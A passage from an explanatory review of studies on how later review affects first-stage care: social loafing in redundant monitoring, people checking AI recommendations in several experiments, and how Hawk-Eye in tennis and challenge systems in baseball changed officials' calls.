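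Whether a 25% drop cancels the benefit of a partner depends on how easy the failures are to find. Suppose someone working alone finds 60% of them. Each partner then finds 45%, and if their misses are independent, together they find about 70%, which is still more than one person alone. Under the same assumption, the pair loses its advantage only when a person working alone would find about 89% or more. The plant task may well have been that easy, since Cymek and colleagues say that one motivated and diligent person can usually check such a system completely. Partners who tended to miss the same failures would also have lost some of the advantage.

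*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also included people who shared the task but expected individual feedback afterwards. Each checked about as much as a person working alone and found about as many failures, and their pairs did outperform a single person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had also found that expecting feedback reduced loafing. Feedback in the 2018 experiments was due only after the session, so people worked harder because they expected someone to see what each of them had done, not because the feedback had taught them to monitor better.

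### Checking one after the other

Partners who monitor in parallel do the same job at the same time without seeing each other's work. In layered review, the reviewer usually has the first stage's answers and can learn from them how good the first stage is, while the first-stage worker can only guess how careful the reviewer will be. The first-stage worker also starts with all the errors still to find, whereas a reviewer may go through a hundred cases to find one. Unlike the partners in the chemical plant, the first-stage worker has someone who will read their answers, including the bad ones.

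These differences make it risky to apply the plant results to a first stage, but researchers have run few experiments on checking in sequence. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, most research on doubled human checks concerns people working in parallel.

In 2022, Cymek and Manzey had two people inspect the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person could see the first person's results and learned that the first made almost no errors. Over time, people in the second position checked less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole inspection alone. The pair still did better than a single ordinary checker, because the nearly perfect first inspection left few defects to miss. *Lean back or lean in* (2023) summarises this study and found a similar drop in detection when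 a robot went first.

Here it was the reviewer who loafed. Blinded review would remove one reason for this, because reviewers who can't see the first answers can't learn that those answers are nearly always right. But reviewers might still loaf, as the partners in the chemical plant did even though they couldn't see each other's checks.

Conte and Jacobs (1997) had participants check transcripts containing 12 planted errors. Some worked alone, and others believed that a fellow student, a faculty member, a computer, or a student and a faculty member together would do the same check before or after them. Bertović reports that people working alone made fewer errors than people in a chain, and that people in a chain loafed more when they thought the other checker was highly reliable. They loafed less when their own work was identifiable. Conte and Jacobs concluded that a backup can either strengthen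 or obscure accountability, depending on its status. A respected reviewer may make a first-stage worker less careful, because that reviewer is the most likely to fix a mistake, or more careful, because making a mistake in front of that reviewer is the most embarrassing.

Bertović ran the most direct test of the first position, with people who had some background in non-destructive testing (looking for flaws in a component without damaging it). The 29 participants, 23 trainees and 6 researchers, examined 20 ultrasonic images of part of a copper canister for spent nuclear fuel. The images contained 37 flaws, which participants had to find and measure. Everyone did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat it after them. The order of the two rounds varied.

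Bertović predicted that participants would make less effort when they expected a partner, but found no significant difference. Participants missed one flaw on average in both rounds and raised no false alarms. They measured about five flaws wrongly when they believed they were alone and about six when they expected a partner.

Loafing should have been easy, because the results were anonymous and participants believed that a team score would combine the partners' work. Bertović suggests that the trainees may have seen the task as a chance to learn, or may have cared about it because it concerned nuclear waste. They may also have assumed that the checker would be a classmate.

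But the result is weak evidence that a later check has no effect on first-stage care. Bertović inferred effort from accuracy, so someone who put in less effort but still found the flaws would have looked just as diligent. The same people also did both rounds within about an hour and may have settled into one way of working. With 29 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

In a second experiment, 55 people acted as reviewers. They received the same images and a report, supposedly from an earlier inspector, that contained 13 errors. Some read that this inspector had years of experience. Bertović expected this to make them less careful, but it had no detectable effect. The reviewers found more flaws than the report listed and removed most of its false alarms, but their results contained as many measurement errors as the report.

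The reviewers could see that the report was poor, and most rated their own work above the inspector's. Cymek and Manzey's second checkers saw nearly perfect work and relaxed. In both experiments, reviewers seem to have responded to the quality of the work they were checking. A first-stage worker can't respond to the quality of the reviewer's work in this way, because the reviewer hasn't started yet.

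Bertović had meant to plant only nine errors. The others were discovered afterwards, when a computer algorithm's results differed from a professional inspector's reference answers.

### Who will judge the work, and when

Expecting feedback restored people's effort in the chemical plant, but being answerable to someone doesn't always improve judgment. According to Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached a decision than about how it turned out.

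When these conditions are not met, people who are held accountable often move towards the audience's view if they know it, which takes less effort than working out the answer. If they have already committed to a position, they tend to look for arguments to defend it. Even when they think carefully, people who expect to justify a prediction sometimes give more weight to irrelevant details.

In auditing, junior staff record their tests and conclusions in working papers, which a more senior colleague routinely reviews. *Electronic versus Face-to-Face Review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) compared auditors who expected a face-to-face review with auditors who expected an electronic one. Those who expected to meet the reviewer felt more accountable, made better judgments and relied less on the previous year's papers, but they took longer. Expecting a meeting seems to make a mistake worse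 for the person who made it, as a higher *k* does in the formula for the first stage's stake. The study compared two forms of review, so it doesn't show how either would compare with no review.

More scrutiny can also reduce effort. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, cite an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval in which monitoring beyond a certain level lowered effort. Later revisions can hide who was careful. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd*, uses a theoretical model to argue that paying a report's writer for the final result stops working as an incentive when reviewers can overturn a flawed report. In the model, paying for agreement between the first and last versions works better.

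### When the judge is an AI

Almog and colleagues tested whether it matters to workers that an AI will judge them. They paid 208 people in the United States to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a human would. Neither group knew about the other. Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions from both groups out of 9.

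| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT wrote more, by 27.8% of a standard deviation. But for captions of the same length, their grades were 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation lower, depending on who graded and how.

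The graduate students' unadjusted grades point the other way, with the captions written for ChatGPT ahead by 0.10 points. But the students gave about 1 more point for every 100 extra characters, so the 22 extra characters in those captions account for about 0.22 points. At equal length, the captions written for ChatGPT come out about 0.12 points behind. Adjusting for length may not be the right comparison, because the writers chose the length, and an employer who wants detailed captions might prefer the ones written for ChatGPT. The fairest reading is that people who expected an AI judge wrote longer captions that were slightly less good for their length.

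It is also unclear whether the people judged by ChatGPT took less care. Captions with pasted text took far less time, and the difference in time between the groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for pasting. Pasting, which the researchers used as a sign of outside help, doesn't explain the lower quality, since pasted captions tended to get higher grades. One possible explanation is that people value praise from a machine less. When asked how happy a high score from their judge made them, apart from the money, those with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5 and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09.

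An organisation might accept slightly lower quality to save money. Grading every caption with ChatGPT cost $11.67 plus a day's work on the code, compared with $6,480 for the graduate students.

The experiment provides less evidence about the safety-net effect, because its judges graded captions but never corrected them. Someone who wrote a bad caption lost the chance of a dollar. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) points out that review can both expose an error and correct it, but the review in Almog and colleagues' experiment only exposed errors. The experiment also had no group whose work nobody would judge, so it can't show whether people do better or worse work when they expect an AI judge than when they expect no judge.

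### An hour in the laboratory and years on the job

The participants in these experiments knew that researchers were recording what they did, which itself gave them a reason to make an effort. Cymek makes this point in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, and expects the loss of motivation to be much greater in long, routine shifts where workers get little feedback. She wants tests with skilled workers in real workplaces. Consistent with her expectation, the plant operators with partners and Cymek and Manzey's second checkers both checked less as their sessions went on. But 48 minutes of work is limited evidence of how people would behave over a career. The decline might level off after a week, or continue until a missed fault alarmed the workers.

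Errors are also much more common in the laboratory. Bertović's images averaged nearly two flaws each, so participants regularly saw that looking was worthwhile. An inspector whose components are almost always sound rarely sees this, whether or not a colleague will check the work afterwards.

Real colleagues also get to know each other. German nuclear safety rules require the plant owner and an authorised inspector to carry out certain manual ultrasonic tests independently. Bertović notes that the two often know each other anyway because the field is small, and that both are likely to know what earlier inspections found. Trust built up over ten years could give the first inspector a much stronger reason to relax than a sentence in an experimenter's instructions, but it could also make them more ashamed to hand over poor work.

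The first inspectors in Bertović's experiment received no feedback from their imaginary partners. A clerk whose files never come back with corrections may eventually conclude that her work is good or that nobody reads it. If she does get corrections, she can learn from her mistakes. Years of review could therefore make her more accurate, even if expecting review makes her less careful on any given day. An experiment that ends before participants receive any corrections can measure only the effect of expecting review.

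## Experiments on people who check an AI's first decision

An AI can't tell while it works that its reviewer has stopped reading, but the reviewer's habits still determine how much its mistakes matter. If the reviewer approves everything, the final error rate is the same as the AI's. The AI's makers also learn nothing from the review, because approved mistakes look the same to them as approved correct answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, point out that answers reviewed by people are often used to train later models. Errors that a reviewer misses or introduces can therefore affect the next version's first decisions.

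The researchers held the AI's output fixed in the experiments below, and in several they invented it. These experiments can show how many errors reviewers catch and how many they add, but not whether developers test an AI less thoroughly because they expect a person to check it.

### Looking without seeing

In *Lean back or lean in*, 42 students searched images of 320 circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The researchers told the others that a robot arm called Panda had already inspected the boards, and red marks showed what it had supposedly found.

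The boards had 96 defects. Panda marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session, but only 19 of the 24 in the last quarter. Students who had the marks found an average of 3.3 of the 5 defects Panda missed, while students working alone found 4.2.

Each image was blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board. Both also sped up, from about 19 seconds per image to about 11, and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suspect that students with the marks kept searching in the same way but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this to a study in which most pilots looked at their flight mode display without noticing that the mode was wrong. If they are right, a manager can't rule out over-reliance by recording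 how long reviewers spend on a file or how much of it they open.

Another possible explanation is that students with Panda's marks may have stopped expecting unmarked defects, or had less practice at spotting them, because they came across none for about an hour while the other students were finding defects the whole time. The evidence is also fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

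The marks still improved the overall result. Students working alone found about 80% of all defects. Panda and a student together found about 98%, assuming the students left Panda's correct marks in place. If those students had been as attentive as the ones working alone, the figure would have been about 99%. The lapse in attention therefore roughly doubled the number of missed defects, from 0.8 to 1.7 per 100, but a student working alone would have missed about 19.

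### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's advice or make an effort that always reveals the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, and the effort subtracts *C* from that, where *C* is less than a half. She makes the effort only if the chance that the advice is wrong is greater than *C*.

Suppose *C* is 0.1 and the AI's advice is 88% certain for every candidate. She checks them all and makes no mistakes. If the AI improves to 92%, checking is no longer worth the effort, and 8% of her decisions are wrong. A perfect AI would bring the errors back to zero, so combined accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves. The model relies heavily on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. It also implies that distrusting the AI can never make decisions worse, because distrust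 only leads to more checking.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and decide which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an AI and knew its accuracy, which was about 75%, 85% or almost 100%. The first 12 résumés were practice, with feedback, and only the remaining 32 counted.

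| Accuracy of the AI | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The accuracy and time figures for the groups with AI come from adding Dell'Acqua's estimated differences to the average for recruiters without AI.

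Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the 75% accurate AI than with the 85% accurate one. When decisions were scored as right or wrong, the difference was about one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted how sure recruiters were (about 0.2 points, p ≈ 0.05). Most of the weaker AI's benefit was among more experienced recruiters.

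Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters with no AI, while the 75% AI made recruiters look for ten seconds longer. These times don't quite fit the title's image of falling asleep either.

A much larger effect in the table runs counter to the idea of over-reliance. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but they were right only 74% of the time. They rejected its advice on about 26 of every 100 résumés. These averages imply that they corrected roughly 8 wrong recommendations and overrode roughly 18 correct ones. Retraining the AI on those overrides would have taught it mistakes about two thirds of the time. The instructions may have contributed, since they described the AI's errors as involving candidates who were close calls, and a recruiter could regard almost any candidate as a close call.

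### When a correction takes extra work

Beck and colleagues studied 2,784 online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Each worker saw ten tables and either accepted the AI's figure or flagged it as wrong. The researchers varied three things at random:

- Some workers who flagged a figure also had to type in the correct one.
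- The AI's first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the AI's figure was wrong in four of them.

Workers who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. The extra typing seems to have made workers more reluctant to flag a figure without much changing how well they could tell wrong figures from correct ones.

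Whether that is good or bad depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is nearly always right, in most cases the reviewer can only make a correct answer wrong, so making corrections laborious might lower the final error rate. But it would be a bad choice where accepting a mistake does far more harm than making an unnecessary correction. Developers would also receive fewer corrections, though each would include the reviewer's answer. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them.

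The accuracy of the first three figures made no measurable difference to how workers treated the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change workers' habits, whereas the circuit-board students saw an hour of faultless marks. The bonus had no measurable effect either, but one worker in ten won it, so it was worth less than 8 pence per worker on average. We therefore can't infer much about the effect of larger bonuses.

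Some errors got through because workers didn't know enough to recognise them, and paying closer attention would not have helped. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they couldn't spot without understanding the reporting rules.

Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these workers may explain the difference. The test also favoured sceptics, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If the AI were right 95% of the time, equally sceptical workers might do worse than more trusting colleagues.

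### Less effort and too little trust

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 1,501 people in the United States judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

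Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI, but they did not always follow it. When the AI's estimate was 50%, which gave no help, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had accepted the AI's answer.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on statements with an estimate of 100% than on those with an estimate of 50%. People can trust the AI enough to cut their search short but not enough to accept its answer, because deciding how long to search is separate from deciding how much weight to give the results. A person can search quickly because the AI seems sure, find something that appears to contradict it, and then give that finding too much weight.

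The researchers estimated that, on a scale of log odds, participants gave the AI's evidence about 0.8 times its proper weight and their own evidence about 1.6 times. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI's estimate is 80% (odds of 4 to 1 in favour of true), and a participant's quick search turns up evidence that favours false by 5 to 2. Combining these correctly gives odds of 4 × 2/5, or 1.6 to 1, so the statement is 62% likely to be true. With the participants' weights, the odds become 4^0.8 × (2/5)^1.6, or about 0.7 to 1, so the statement seems only 41% likely to be true and the participant answers "false".

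Participants lost accuracy mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. Of the statements that they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting only the weight participants gave to the AI would raise it by 0.1. Shorter searches did little harm. Seeing the AI's estimates made participants' own evidence point to the right answer only 0.1 points less often on average, but 2.7 points less often for statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

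These results contradict the part of Dell'Acqua's model in which distrust can never hurt. In the model, a recruiter who distrusts the AI investigates and finds the truth, but the fact-checkers who distrusted the AI often found weak evidence and believed that instead.

### How far people defer to machines

Recruiters with a nearly perfect AI were right only 85% of the time, so they must have rejected some of its correct decisions. The fact-checkers also overruled the AI too often in the cases where it was most reliable. These results contradict the claim, often made by critics of human oversight, that people simply approve what a machine proposes.

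In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested deference more directly by changing only whether a score was said to come from an AI or a person. Education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. The experts were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

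The study measured how far the teachers' revised marks remained from a fair mark. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that this gap was 22% larger when a harsh score was labelled as AI-generated than when it was labelled as human. For scores that were too lenient, the label made no significant difference. A general habit of deferring to machines should have widened the gap in both cases. The teachers' opinions of AI don't explain the pattern either, since Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that they said they distrusted it.

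Reviewers can also trust an AI too much on some cases and too little on others. By the same rough arithmetic, recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI overrode 18 correct recommendations per 100 résumés and accepted about 7 wrong ones. A manager could not detect either problem from their follow rate of 74%.

People may be more likely to over-rely on an AI when its errors are rare and consist of leaving something out, as with the circuit boards. A recruiter who sees a recommendation to reject a candidate has a specific claim to dispute, whereas an inspector who sees an unmarked board has to search all of it to find anything wrong. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the rarity and the form of errors separately.

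### Changing what the reviewer sees and decides

The researchers used the results of the fact-checking experiment to design several arrangements, then tested five on 2,000 new participants. In two of them, the AI decided the cases where its estimate was far from 50% and people handled the rest. The times are averages over all statements, including those no person saw.

| Arrangement | Final accuracy | Human time per statement |
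|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

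The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. When people had to judge every statement, seeing the AI's estimates made them more accurate, but they still did slightly worse than the AI. Giving them only the uncertain statements raised accuracy further and cut their time by more than half. Showing them the AI's estimates for those statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. People in this arrangement helped mostly by judging uncertain statements themselves, and very little by combining their judgment with the AI's.

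None of these experiments asked people to record a judgment first, then see the AI's answer and revise. The fact-checking researchers estimated that a statistical rule combining people's answers with the AI's estimates could reach 75.3%, barely better than the best arrangement in the table. But those answers came from people who had already seen the AI's estimates, so independent judgments might add more.

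The students who inspected circuit boards alone came closest to blinded review in these experiments. Compared with the students who could see the robot Panda's marks, they found more of the defects that Panda missed and took no longer. If the robot and a person had searched separately and their results had been combined, they might therefore have caught more defects with the same amount of searching, though someone would have had to merge the two sets of marks and discard any false alarms.

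Only Beck and colleagues varied the workers' pay, and the bonus they offered was tiny. None of these experiments included Yin and colleagues' proposed scheme, which pays reviewers for catching planted errors.

Human reviewers find it harder to improve on the decisions of a more accurate AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of statements correctly on its own when it could search the web. The researchers predict that people who saw its estimates and made every decision would be right only 83.0% of the time. In their best arrangement, people would decide 13.9% of the statements, and overall accuracy would be 86.7%. Some of the model's apparent errors are faults in the reference answers, which were wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 disagreements that the researchers checked. The predictions assume that people would respond to the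 new model's estimates as they responded to GPT-4o's in 2024. People who had learned from experience that the new model was usually right might overrule it less often.

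## Tennis and baseball before and after automated review

In professional tennis and baseball, cameras tracked the ball for years before players could use the results to overturn a call. The cameras also cover calls that nobody challenges, so researchers can compare first-stage error rates with and without review for experienced officials doing their real jobs. Few organisations know how often their first-stage decisions were wrong before they introduced a check.

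The right answer is also clearer in officiating than in most work. A tennis ball lands in or out, and the officials have no private information that could justify a different answer. By contrast, when a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

### How tennis introduced review

David Almog and Daniel Martin, who worked on the photo-caption experiment, studied tennis with Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*. In March 2006, the main men's tour began letting players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed with an average error of about 3.6 mm. Officials still made every call first, without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. When a player challenged a call, the stadium screen showed Hawk-Eye's ruling to the players and the crowd. Players had two or three challenges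 per set and lost one only when the official was right.

The researchers used 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, with 109 from seven tournaments before review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it, counting each year's event separately. Hawk-Eye recorded where each ball bounced but not what the official called, so the researchers inferred the calls from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, the official must have called it in. They used the tour's records of challenges to recover the calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned, and checked their matching against video of 43 matches.

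### More balls called in

Review changed the calls on balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, less than a third of a ball's width. Without review, officials mistakenly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed just out. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for factors such as the ball's speed, the score and the round of the tournament. Officials mistakenly called "out" on balls that landed just in 4.1 points less often with review. Overall, they called 49.0% of balls this close "in" with review, compared with 42.8% without it.

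Officials wrongly called balls in more often and wrongly called balls out less often, which suggests that they now needed less evidence to call a ball in. If they had only looked more carefully, both kinds of mistake should have become rarer.

The researchers favor the explanation that the two mistakes have different remedies. When Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was really out, the challenger normally wins the point and the dispute ends. When it overturns an "out" call, the rally has already stopped, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, depending on whether the other player could have returned the ball. Players can dispute that decision too, so officials have good reason to want to avoid this type of reversal.

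Among balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls. Officials who wanted to minimize public corrections would therefore have called more balls out, the opposite of the actual shift. For the incentive formula to explain the shift, the penalty for a caught error, *k*, would have to be considerably higher for a mistaken "out" call than for a mistaken "in" call.

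Officials may have called more balls in to avoid arguments, but an official who cared only about the final result would have done the same, because review corrected wrong "in" calls more often and more cleanly than wrong "out" calls. Similarly, a school nurse might refer doubtful rashes because a doctor can easily dismiss a false alarm.

Officials may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they were calling too many balls out. Without review, they made 8.3 mistaken "out" calls and 5.6 mistaken "in" calls per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line. With review, they made 6.3 and 6.2. A bias towards "out" is consistent with research on how people see moving objects. The share of very close balls that officials called "in" had been falling by about 0.6 percentage points a month before review, and it rose by about 0.6 points a month afterwards. This gradual shift is consistent with learning, though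 a fear of reversals could also build up over time.

### Whether officials took less care

For all balls within 100 mm of the line, the first-stage error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points with review, from a starting rate of 13.6%. The standard error was 0.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance. In a 2024 version of the study, the researchers reported that review reduced errors on close calls overall. In the November 2026 version, they report only that they found no evidence of worse accuracy.

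Even that weaker result makes a large safety-net effect across these calls as a whole unlikely, because the estimate and its standard error imply a range from about 2.7 points better to 0.5 points worse.

The exception was serves within 20 mm of the line, where officials' error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%. Serves average 150 km/h, compared with 83 km/h for other shots, so these are among the hardest calls in the game. But on balls between 20 and 100 mm from the line, the error rate fell by about 2 percentage points for both serves and other shots. Officials who had stopped concentrating would probably have done worse on those easier calls too.

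Tennis challenges also corrected only 489 of the officials' 1,769 mistakes within 100 mm of the line, or 28%, so officials could not rely on Hawk-Eye to fix most of their errors. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people behave when a reviewer checks every case, as Nevada's referees must. It doesn't compare review with no scrutiny either, because television commentators were already using Hawk-Eye replays to point out mistakes before 2006.

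### How firm the tennis result is

Tournaments did not adopt review at random. The matches without it came from only seven tournaments, and almost all were played earlier, so other changes in those years could have affected the calls. A leading official of the period told the researchers that umpires' training and assessment had not changed substantially, and that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

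The researchers' main test compares the change in errors just outside the line with the average change in the first 40 mm inside it. The gap is 14.5 percentage points (p = 0.034). When they used only the 17 tournaments they observed both with and without review, the gap shrank to 10.2 points and the p-value rose to 0.152, partly because the sample was smaller. The 4.1-point fall in mistaken "out" calls is not significant on its own either (p = 0.256), although the fall was clearer among balls 20 to 40 mm inside the line, at 7.7 points. Officials probably started calling more close balls in, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

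### What review is worth when officials respond

In 2005, a tennis tour could have forecast the benefit of Hawk-Eye in the obvious way, by multiplying the number of mistakes officials were making by the share that review would correct. The researchers compared this forecast with what happened. The table converts their figures to mistakes per 1,000 balls within 100 mm of the line, rounded to whole numbers.

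| | No review | Forecast if officials don't change | Review as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls at first | 56 | 56 | 62 |
| Mistaken "out" calls at first | 83 | 83 | 63 |
| Mistakes corrected | 0 | 37 | 34 |
| Mistaken "in" calls left | 56 | 37 | 41 |
| Mistaken "out" calls left | 83 | 65 | 49 |
| All mistakes left | 139 | 102 | 90 |

Review was forecast to remove 37 mistakes, but the final number of mistakes was 49 lower than without review. If all mistakes are equally bad and corrections cost nothing, the tour could justify spending about 32% more on Hawk-Eye than it could based on the forecast.

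The officials' response left about 4 more mistaken "in" calls and 16 fewer mistaken "out" calls than forecast. The response therefore makes review less valuable if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call.

The officials' response to review can reverse a decision to buy Hawk-Eye. The researchers assume that the system costs $50,000 per court per week, in 2007 dollars, and that a court has 625 close calls in that time. An organisation might put the harm of a mistaken "out" call at $400 and that of a mistaken "in" call at $4,000. In a forecast that ignores the officials' response, Hawk-Eye pays for itself if a mistaken "out" call costs at least $386, so the organisation would buy it. Allowing for the response raises the threshold to $435, so the purchase would lose money.

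Corrections can also have drawbacks, such as requiring a replay. If correcting a mistake were as bad as leaving it, then under the forecast review would not be worth buying at any price. It could still be worth buying if it led officials to make fewer mistakes in the first place.

The 32% figure deserves little weight because it comes from the raw fall of 1.4 points in the first-stage error rate. After adjustment, the fall is 1.1 points, and that estimate is uncertain. If the true fall were zero, officials would only have exchanged one kind of mistake for the other.

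### Baseball's new check and new strike zone

In baseball, an umpire behind home plate judges every pitch that the batter doesn't swing at. The pitch is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an imaginary box over the plate, and a ball if it misses. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge these calls. A tracking system then makes the final ruling, which everyone in the stadium can see. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right.

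Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4,114,256 calls from 2015 to August 2026 and 8,447 challenges from 2026. The system overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. TSN's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut season* (2026) gave a figure of 54% for the full season. Both rates are far above the umpires' overall error rate, because players challenge calls they think are wrong. Three weeks into the season, players had challenged about one call in 39, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*.

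Lee and colleagues separated the umpires' decision threshold from their sensitivity. For each edge of the zone, they modelled the probability of a strike call as

1 / (1 + e^(−(*d* + *α*)/*σ*)),

where *d* is how many inches inside the edge the pitch was. The threshold is *α*, the distance by which the umpire's own boundary lies outside the edge. Sensitivity depends on *σ*, which measures how gradually the calls change from ball to strike, so a smaller *σ* means a sharper boundary. In 2026, *σ* was about 0.8 inches for the most common type of fastball. An umpire would therefore call a strike on about 73% of pitches 0.8 inches inside his own boundary and 27% of those 0.8 inches outside it.

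Both quantities had been changing for years, so the researchers extended the 2015–2025 trends by a year and compared them with the 2026 data. At the bottom and both sides, the umpires' boundary had moved further inwards, towards the automated zone, than the trend predicted. Its sharpness was about what the trend predicted. As in tennis, the threshold moved, but there was no clear sign of a change in sensitivity.

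In 2026, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of common fastballs just outside the strike zone, down from an average of 41.9% in 2015–2025. They still called balls on about 15% of those just inside it. For changeups, a slower type of pitch, the rate of mistaken strikes fell from 40.8% to 20.2%, but the rate of mistaken balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

The league redefined the strike zone in the same season, so not all of this can be credited to review. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) traced the league's seven years of experiments with automated calls in *Inside Baseball*, partly through interviews with seven of its executives. The rulebook zone is three-dimensional and runs from just below the batter's kneecap to halfway between his shoulders and the top of his trousers. The automated zone is a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. The league chose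 challenges over full automation partly because only 8% of players and coaches wanted a machine to make every call.

Umpires therefore became subject to challenges and a new strike zone at the same time. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the 2026 zone, so some earlier calls counted as mistakes may have been correct by the standards of the time. Their model of the boundary adjusts for differences between the official zones. But every umpire switched at once, so there was no comparison group to show what effect the new zone would have had without challenges.

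Other changes also complicate the comparison. FanSided's *ABS is changing MLB umpire behavior more than anyone expected* reports that called strikes just outside the zone fell from 2.1% of all pitches in 2024 to 1.6% in 2025, before challenges began in regular-season games, and then only to 1.5% in early 2026. Its writer thinks umpires were preparing for review, but a drop in one year could have many causes. Umpires can also ask the system's operator during a game whether they are calling strikes too wide, according to Fox News' *MLB's new automated strike zone has a hidden feature helping umpires*. Any improvement could come partly from this advice. Public accuracy scores from UmpScorecards are not directly comparable before and after the change, because the site adopted the new zone for 2026 and left its older scores unchanged, according to its *Automated Balls and Strikes*.

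South Korea's top league instead gave all ball and strike calls to a machine in 2024. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, found that its human umpires had been 6.1 percentage points more likely to call a strike on a borderline pitch when the batter was ahead in the count, and 6.7 points less likely when he already had two strikes. Both tendencies disappeared once the machine made the calls. American umpires still showed the same kind of tendency under the challenge system. Their strike zone shrank overall, but it was still widest when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and tightest when he had two strikes and no balls.

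### After an overturned call

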